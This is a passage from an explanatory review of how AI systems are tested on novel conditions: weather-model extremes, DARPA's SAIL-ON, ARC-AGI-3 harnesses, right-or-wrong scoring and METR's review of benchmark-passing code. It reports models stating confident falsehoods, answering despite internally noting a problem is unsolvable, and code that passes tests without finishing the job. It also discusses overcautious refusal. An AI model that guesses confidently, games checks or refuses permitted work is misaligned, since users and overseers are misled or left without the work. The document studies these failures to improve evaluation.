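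Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models, including GraphCast, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The researchers concluded that the AI models had trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

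One objection to such a test is that choosing cases where a record occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the earlier comparison confused the type of forecast with its quality. AI models that give a single forecast are trained to minimise the squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow there is an 80 per cent chance of 36 °C and a 20 per cent chance of 42 °C. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict 37.2 °C (0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42), which is below the record. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would predict 42 °C about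 one time in five.

WeatherGen and WeatherNext2 are AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In a test on heat over land in 2022, they missed fewer heat records than ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts, where a miss is a record hotter than every forecast in the set. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, the physics-based set missed 39 to 45 per cent of records, WeatherNext2 missed 9 to 17 per cent and WeatherGen missed 11 to 21 per cent. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts cut their misses to between 9 and 16 per cent.

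The AI models also did better on the *Brier score*, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 scored 24 per cent better than the uncorrected physics-based forecasts and WeatherGen scored 21 per cent better, while statistical correction improved the physics-based score by 14 per cent. Records occurred about as often as WeatherNext2's probabilities implied, but 48 per cent more often than the uncorrected physics-based forecasts implied.

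This is the only test in the three fields that scores warnings directly. A model that gives a record a 30 per cent chance gets some credit if the record occurs, and a model that raises false alarms loses points. Weather forecasting has no equivalent of a safe stop, although a weather service could switch to a physics-based model when an AI forecast looks doubtful.

The two studies of record-breaking weather are compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that a single AI forecast is a poor guide to records, but this doesn't prove that AI models can't predict them. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, so their result doesn't settle the question for cold and wind.

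A local record is also less novel to a model than a cyclone withheld from training. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model has trained on data from both. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast did well at predicting the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

Newer AI models have also done well on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 storms. Two, both already in operational use, improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the whole globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. The model's training data include a worldwide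 database of past cyclones, so its results are good evidence of how it handles similar storms, but they don't show how it would handle one stronger than any in the database.

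## Tests that hide the novelty from the developer

A developer who knows what kind of change a test will include can train the system for it without seeing the exact test cases, as the robot-arm tests with obstacles showed. Testers can avoid this by having one team design the changes and another build the system, then introducing a change during the test without notice.

### Separate teams in SAIL-ON

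The fullest attempt to hide the novelty from developers is DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in November 2019. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), objected that researchers who built AI systems were also inventing the novelty used to test them. It called for some teams to write *novelty generators*, programs that alter a familiar activity such as chess or driving, and for other teams to build agents to cope with the alterations. A government team would check the results independently.

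DARPA planned to test each agent in several activities, so that nobody could succeed by building an agent for one game. It also preferred generators with unpredictable output to generators that picked from a long list of prepared situations.

The separation was only partial. Both groups of teams helped revise a shared list of novelty types. The agent teams also received documentation and technical support for the generators, and could write their own for practice. An agent team therefore knew the game and the possible types of change, but not which change would come or when.

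The list had eight levels, which *NovPhy* gives as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. A new kind of chess piece would be a novel object, for example, and a new way to win would be a novel goal. The teams later graded the novelties as easy, medium or hard, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023).

DARPA wanted separate scores for noticing a change and for acting well after it. Both would depend on how much the agent had experienced since the change, measured, for example, in poker hands played since sevens became wild. Evaluators could then tell an agent that adjusts after five hands from one that needs fifty.

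A detection score should also be reported with a false alarm rate, because an agent that announces a change in every trial will never miss one. Even rare false alarms add up over a trial. If the change comes after 50 games and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each of them, it will raise at least one false alarm before the change in about 39 per cent of trials (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39).

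### Monopoly with altered rules

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one SAIL-ON agent performed at Monopoly. An independent evaluator, funded separately by DARPA, ran trials in which the agent played 100 games against three programmed opponents. The evaluator introduced a change in one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. In the table, AN, CN and RN probably stand for attribute novelty, class novelty and representation novelty. All figures are percentages.

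| Novelty | Detection | Best competitor's detection | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| AN, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| AN, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| AN, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| CN, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| CN, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| CN, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| RN, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
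| RN, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| RN, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

Detecting more changes did not mean playing better after them. Under hard class novelty, the agent detected about half of the changes, yet its win rate fell from 76.5 to 28.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected if all four players were equal. It kept 38 per cent of its ordinary win rate, while the best competitor kept 68 per cent despite detecting only half as many changes. Under medium and hard representation novelty, the agent missed two-thirds of the changes but won slightly more often than usual.

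Medium attribute novelty helped the agent, which won 94 per cent of games in that condition, so the condition was novel but not adverse for this agent. An average over all nine rows would combine changes that ruined the agent's strategy with changes that made the game easier.

The table has no column for false alarms, so the detection rates are hard to judge. The rates also seem to rest on few trials, since values such as 3.33 and 90.32 per cent match 1 success in 30 and 28 in 31. With about 30 trials per row, a gap like the one between 32 and 48 per cent could easily be chance.

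### Novel to whom?

SAIL-ON's teams needed a definition of novelty that would work in domains as different as Monopoly and image recognition. Boult and colleagues, who came from several of the research groups involved, wrote their framework after repeatedly running into poorly specified problems and inconsistent terms. They define novelty relative to a system's experience and distinguish between tolerating novel inputs, detecting them and adapting to them. The Monopoly results support this distinction.

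*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines novelty as the difference between two environments, without reference to any agent. It describes environments in a language based on PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, so a program can transform one environment into endless others without an expert inventing each change. But the method generates novelty before considering other requirements, so many of the changes might interest no one.

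The definition of novelty matters when a developer keeps its training data private. Outsiders can still check whether two environments differ, but the system might have trained in the "new" one thousands of times.

### Games without instructions

SAIL-ON's agents played a familiar game that changed partway through. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) instead tests general-purpose models on entirely new games. The official prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and must work out what each action does. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

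Of the 135 games, 25 are public and serve only as a demonstration, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. The hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones by design, so practice on the public games should help less.

The designers also check that the games differ from one another. They flag two games if a single program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is lenient because it catches only pairs in which the second game adds almost nothing to the first. If each separate solution has 100 lines, for example, the designers would flag the pair only if a program of 100 lines or fewer could solve both.

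The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the model's number of actions and h is a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. It has clearly learned something about the game, although the score is low.

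*ARC-AGI-3* describes every game as solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games.

### From under 1 to 99.9 per cent

Models' scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at release in March 2026, and the foundation's revised paper in April reported 0.50 per cent. The next three scores in the table come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the Claude Opus 5 score from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

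| Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release) | 0.50% | Official |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | Official |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

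OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

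These differences make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Sol got its score on the easier public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. It is fairer to compare Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

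Memory made more difference to Astra than longer reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent). Perhaps without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into the notes it could keep.

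François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. A harness from Duke University shows why, because its strategy did not carry over reliably to other games. Researchers developed it using three public games. When used on two games that are not on their paper's list of three, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one but left it at 0 on the other.

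*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts any change to what an agent is told or shown as a different environment, even if the task stays the same. On that view, Astra's two results come from two related tests. The Standard result is better for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer using those settings would get. ARC Prize now publishes both.

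### Unfamiliar but safe

Astra, run on the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand of its own and planned from them. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games. The result is strong evidence that a current model can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by trying things.

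That world is also very forgiving. It doesn't change while the model thinks, and an action taken in the same state always has the same effect. No tool breaks, and nobody tries to mislead the player. A bad move may lose a life or use up extra actions, but the model can undo moves and nobody gets hurt. The games are novel, but they aren't adverse in the way a broken sensor or a failed payment is. ARC Prize itself notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

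ARC-AGI-3 also makes it clear from the first screen that the model has to learn new rules. SAIL-ON's agents had to detect that rules they already relied on had stopped working. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't score this, and it gives no credit to a model that reports that it doesn't understand a game.

The benchmark's paper argues that counting actions accounts for risk, because an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards. This is reasonable if all actions are about equally dangerous. But outside a game, an agent that reached its goal in three steps by deleting a customer's files would score better than one that took a safe route of ten steps.

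### How hidden tests wear out

The private test tasks in ARC Prize's two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, possibly by the million. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, on purpose or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This strongly suggests that the model had learned from ARC material, though not that it had seen the hidden tasks.

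A single playthrough can be enough to spoil a game as a test of novelty. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, from the software vendor Agno, reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on public games with no preparation and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model that had already played them. The semi-private games face a related risk, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its provider's servers.

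Outsiders also can't tell how much a developer has trained a model for a type of test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games.

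Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5's gains on Witness were broader than that game suggested, though still far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither knew what Anthropic had trained on, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from practice with the format.

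Replacing worn-out tests takes money and people. DARPA allocated $1.2 million to the University of Southern California and Purdue University team that worked on Monopoly, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020). UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* reports that the university received $1.6 million over three and a half years for its part in one agent team. In slides about another agent, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues thank four outside teams for making its evaluation possible.

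ARC Prize set up its own game studio and had 486 people try 414 candidate games to arrive at its 135 games. At $115 or more per person, the participants' basic fees came to at least about $56,000. Running the models costs more. Astra's 12 listed runs on the semi-private games cost about $359,000 in total. Other researchers can avoid some of this expense by using published testbeds such as *NovPhy* and *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for measuring how agents respond to novelty. But a developer can study a published testbed before the test, so its changes are no longer hidden.

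## What a success score leaves out

Hiding a test from the developer makes its conditions more novel but doesn't change what the tester counts. A system earns no credit for admitting confusion in ARC-AGI-3 or for stopping safely in the robot-arm tests. Critics of AI evaluation see this as a general fault in how the field reports results.

Benchmark designers fix the task, the setting and the scoring rule in advance. The rule sorts every attempt into success or failure, and the published score is the share of successes. A failure that wastes a minute therefore lowers the score as much as one that empties a bank account, and a failure that the system reported counts the same as one that nobody noticed. A reader who has only the score can't tell whether the system fails gracefully.

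This reasoning is hard to fault for a single success rate. It remains unclear how many tests report only that rate, how much the omission matters in practice, and whether testers could do better at a reasonable cost.

### Equal scores, unequal costs

In this invented example, a company tries two agents on the same 1,000 invoices, and each handles 900 correctly. When an agent flags a problem, an employee takes over the invoice at a cost of $5. An ordinary mistake that the agent doesn't flag costs $50 to find and correct later. A payment to the wrong account costs $10,000, which the company never gets back.

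| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct invoices | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged failures, $5 each | 80 | 0 |
| Unflagged failures, $50 each | 20 | 95 |
| Unflagged failures, $10,000 each | 0 | 5 |
| Total cost of failures | $1,400 | $54,750 |

Both agents have a success rate of 90 per cent, but B's failures cost 39 times as much as A's. Five of B's failures were payments that account for $50,000 of its total. If B's developer fixed the other 95 failures, B's success rate would rise to 99.5 per cent, but its failures would still cost about 36 times as much as A's. A buyer who compared only the success rates would then wrongly choose B.

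The average cost per task is

(1 − a) · [w · c_w + (1 − w) · c_s],

where a is the success rate, w is the share of failures that come with a warning, and c_w and c_s are the average costs of a failure with and without one. For A this gives 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), or $1.40. For B, w is zero and c_s is $547.50, so the cost is $54.75. A benchmark that reports only successes supplies a and leaves the reader to guess the other three numbers. Published papers seldom fill the gap, and about two-thirds of the heart MRI studies described earlier had no failure analysis.

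### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

The scoring rule can also make systems worse, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering every question, however unsure it is.

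Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark each response from 1 to 10. Judging by the marking guide, an honest "I don't know" may still get a lower mark than a fair answer containing false statements.

Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is ahead by two percentage points. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer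 loses L points, the models tie when 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, which gives L ≈ 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 4 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good.

The usual repair is to subtract points for errors and give zero for abstaining. With a penalty of L, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is above zero only when

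p > L / (1 + L).

A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident can set the penalty L for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The penalty is then 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, the expected score from answering is 0.2 points at 80 per cent confidence and −0.2 at 70 per cent.

Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades, and examiners tell students about the penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that testers also state the penalty in the prompt when they test models, which they call an *open rubric*. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score under that penalty, and GPT-5's rose from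 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. They were still far too confident.

This fix separates warned failures from silent ones, but it penalises every error equally. With a penalty of 3, agent A would score 900 − 60 = 840 points and agent B 900 − 300 = 600. B now ranks lower, as it should, but the scores don't show that its failures cost 39 times as much as A's. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

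### Risk and coverage

One penalty suits one kind of user. A *risk-coverage curve* lets each user choose. It requires a confidence value for every answer, and the tester then imagines that the system answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of questions it would answer, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(τ) = (number of answers with confidence ≥ τ) / (number of questions)

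risk(τ) = (number of those answers that are wrong) / (number of answers with confidence ≥ τ).

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence values are more likely to be correct. The table shows three points on an invented curve for a system that gets 80 of 100 questions right when it must answer them all.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Risk | Score with penalty 3 | Score with penalty 9 |
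|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 | −100 |
| 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 56 | 20 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 46 | 40 |

A user who loses three points per error should let this system answer 80 questions, and one who loses nine should let it answer 50. Another system might have the same 80 per cent accuracy but confidence values unrelated to whether it is right. Its risk would stay at about 20 per cent at every coverage, and the user who loses nine points per error should not use it at all. Rabanser and colleagues' discrimination measure checks agents for this weakness.

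The 2026 experiment provides two real data points for each of four models. In its second condition, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded scores that Kalai and colleagues published, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Coverage | Risk | Coverage with check | Risk with check |
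|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check lowered both risk and accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it. The table is a poor guide to which model is best, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

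A curve also holds only for the kind of cases it was measured on. A hospital might choose a threshold that keeps risk at 2 per cent on its own scans, then buy a new scanner. If the model's accuracy drops on the new images while its confidence stays high, risk will rise despite the threshold. A confidence threshold would also not have helped against the ring attack on KataGo, because KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning stayed high until it was too late to recover.

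### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a detector that tests whether an input is out-of-distribution, regardless of what the model answers. Some detectors measure how far the input is from the training examples, using the model's internal representation of each. Others measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, on the assumption that the spread will be more even for unfamiliar inputs. If the result passes a threshold, the system abstains or alerts a person.

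Testers score a detector of unfamiliar inputs on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and report how many unfamiliar inputs it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Both figures depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. How useful the alarms are also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are in use. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in six will be real, and staff may stop checking them.

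A detector can be good at spotting unfamiliar inputs but bad at predicting failure, because systems handle plenty of unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. In the Monopoly trials, one agent won slightly more often than usual under some rule changes that it mostly failed to detect. A more useful test for graceful failure is whether the alarms coincide with the system's mistakes, which a risk-coverage curve measures directly. A detector that worked on one kind of shift may also miss another. This happened to the probes that Stacey and colleagues tested when the probes' training data changed.

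Testers usually don't know what a general-purpose language model was trained on, so they can't be certain which inputs the detector should flag. Many therefore test whether the model abstains when a question has no definite answer, which is easier to verify.

### Questions that nobody could answer

If a person asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential information, and others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion as though it were a fact, or concern events after the model's training ended. The researchers also made new questions by deleting necessary background from answerable mathematics and science problems.

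The study tested 20 models, and another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining. Its judgements matched human ones 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The main measure was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of known mysteries to nearly zero on one of medical cases with missing details. Bigger models in the Llama family did hardly any better than smaller ones.

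Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. Most surprisingly, abstention was 24 per cent lower on average after the extra training, even in mathematics. Letting one of the reasoning-trained models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning included doubts, sometimes after making up the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still not abstain.

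Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini reason before answering, but o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's early reasoning models declined questions more often than its non-reasoning ones.

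The reward the developer uses in training is a more likely explanation. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence q with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward for being right. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward can be o − (q − o)². A model whose true chance of being right is p then does best by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p². It can still guess, but its average reward is lower unless its stated confidence reflects that it is guessing. Damani and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and calibration, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to trade one for the other.

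There is little evidence on the newest models. The four in the 2026 SimpleQA experiment came out in 2025, and all were overconfident when errors were heavily penalised. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates on another factual test, AA-Omniscience, of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and need care. The site also divides GPT-5.5's hallucination rate by its accuracy of 57 per cent and concludes that the model makes 1.51 confident errors for every correct answer. That ratio is meaningless, because 57 and 86 per cent can't both be shares of all the questions. At most, the hallucination rates suggest that leading models still differ a lot in how readily they guess.

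### Code that passes its tests

The failures described so far were scored as failures. A scoring rule can also count unfinished work as a success. Programming is a good place to check for this, because benchmarks usually score code by running automatic tests, while in a real project a person decides whether to accept it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's researchers read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

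Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. In one, the central function was wrong, but the tests hadn't caught it. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, compared with about 80 minutes for the original developers to do one of the 18 tasks from scratch. So the agent had done useful work, but counting four completed tasks would overstate how much. According to a comment accompanying METR's summary on LessWrong, readers shouldn't take the absolute numbers too seriously because the sample is small.

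The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and better designed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 submissions by AI agents, covering 95 problems and five models. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code. Of the AI submissions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

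Reviewers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also gave them 47 solutions by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into 50 per cent. Even after this correction, the benchmark's scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that the maintainers would turn down roughly half of the code that passes the benchmark.

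Reviewers rejected code for reasons ranging from untidy style to breaking other parts of the project or not solving the problem. All of the rejected code had earned full marks on the benchmark. This supports the critics' claim that an AI system can pass a prespecified check without finishing the job, but it is only indirect evidence about harm. Untidy code wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and METR didn't estimate how much harm the broken code would have done if someone had used it.

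The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap appeared on ordinary tasks, none of which involved a novel or adverse condition.

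### In defence of fixed tasks

Defenders of benchmarks can answer that fixed tasks with automatic scores make comparison possible, because anyone can run the same test on next month's model quickly and without paying reviewers. METR doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, every network's accuracy fell but the ranking barely changed, so scores can be inaccurate and still rank models correctly. Human review has problems too, since experienced maintainers turned down a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. But benchmarks rank agents by success rate, so agents A and B would tie.

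Some benchmarks do account for harm or abstention. SimpleQA records unattempted questions separately from wrong answers. ToolMaze counts stopping as a success when a fault has made the task impossible, and the weather researchers scored the probabilities in the forecasts. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes tests in which the main measure is whether the model's output breaks OpenAI's safety policies. But later reports of results often omit this information. Kalai and colleagues note that companies commonly quote SimpleQA accuracy alone, although the benchmark's designers intended otherwise.

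Measures of harm can miss excessive caution. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that only checks for forbidden output, but it would be useless to its users. Too much caution also costs money in the invoice example. Suppose B's 100 failures were all ordinary ones, costing $50 each and $5,000 in total. If A also flagged 720 of its 900 correct invoices, the extra $3,600 of checking would bring its cost to $5,000 as well. When mistakes are cheap, an agent that constantly asks for help is no better than one that never does. AbstentionBench checks for excessive caution by including answerable questions. Its models seldom abstained on those, so in 2025 excessive caution was the smaller problem on that test.

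A success rate close to 100 per cent limits the number of silent failures but does not rule them out. Agent B would still make its five bad payments if its success rate rose to 99.5 per cent. Some questions will stay unanswerable for any model. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a model fresh from its initial training will invent answers at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong unless later training teaches it to abstain.

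### How far the criticism holds

The criticism is correct about success rates used as evidence that a system fails safely. Such a rate is compatible with almost any amount of damage, as the invoice example shows with only five bad cases in a thousand. The criticism is also correct that right-or-wrong scoring gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess. There is weaker evidence that this has made models guess more. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises expected scores and show that models are overconfident, but they didn't train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules.

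What a success score leaves out is not a very convincing objection to fixing tasks in advance, because testers can also decide beforehand to count warnings, unauthorised payments and deleted files. Those counts will be just as comparable as a success rate. It is harder to decide how much each should matter, since a wrong answer that is trivial for a student may be serious for a lift engineer. Testers can leave that decision to readers by publishing how many failures of each kind occurred and how many came with a warning. A hospital and an online shop can then weigh the same results according to how serious each kind of failure would be for them.

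Harms that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. METR's reviewers read the code with no fixed idea of what might be wrong, so they found faults that the automatic tests missed. Testers know least about which harms to look for when conditions are novel, but reading everything soon takes too much work. Keeping a full record of what the agent did takes much less work and lets someone later count a kind of damage that the scoring rule left out.

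## What a finite test can prove

Even a complete test record covers only the trials the tester ran, while a buyer needs to know how the system will handle later cases. Statistics and learning theory give some exact answers, but each depends on an assumption about how the later cases relate to the tested ones.

### A clean run of trials

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones.

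To get the limit for any number of trials, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

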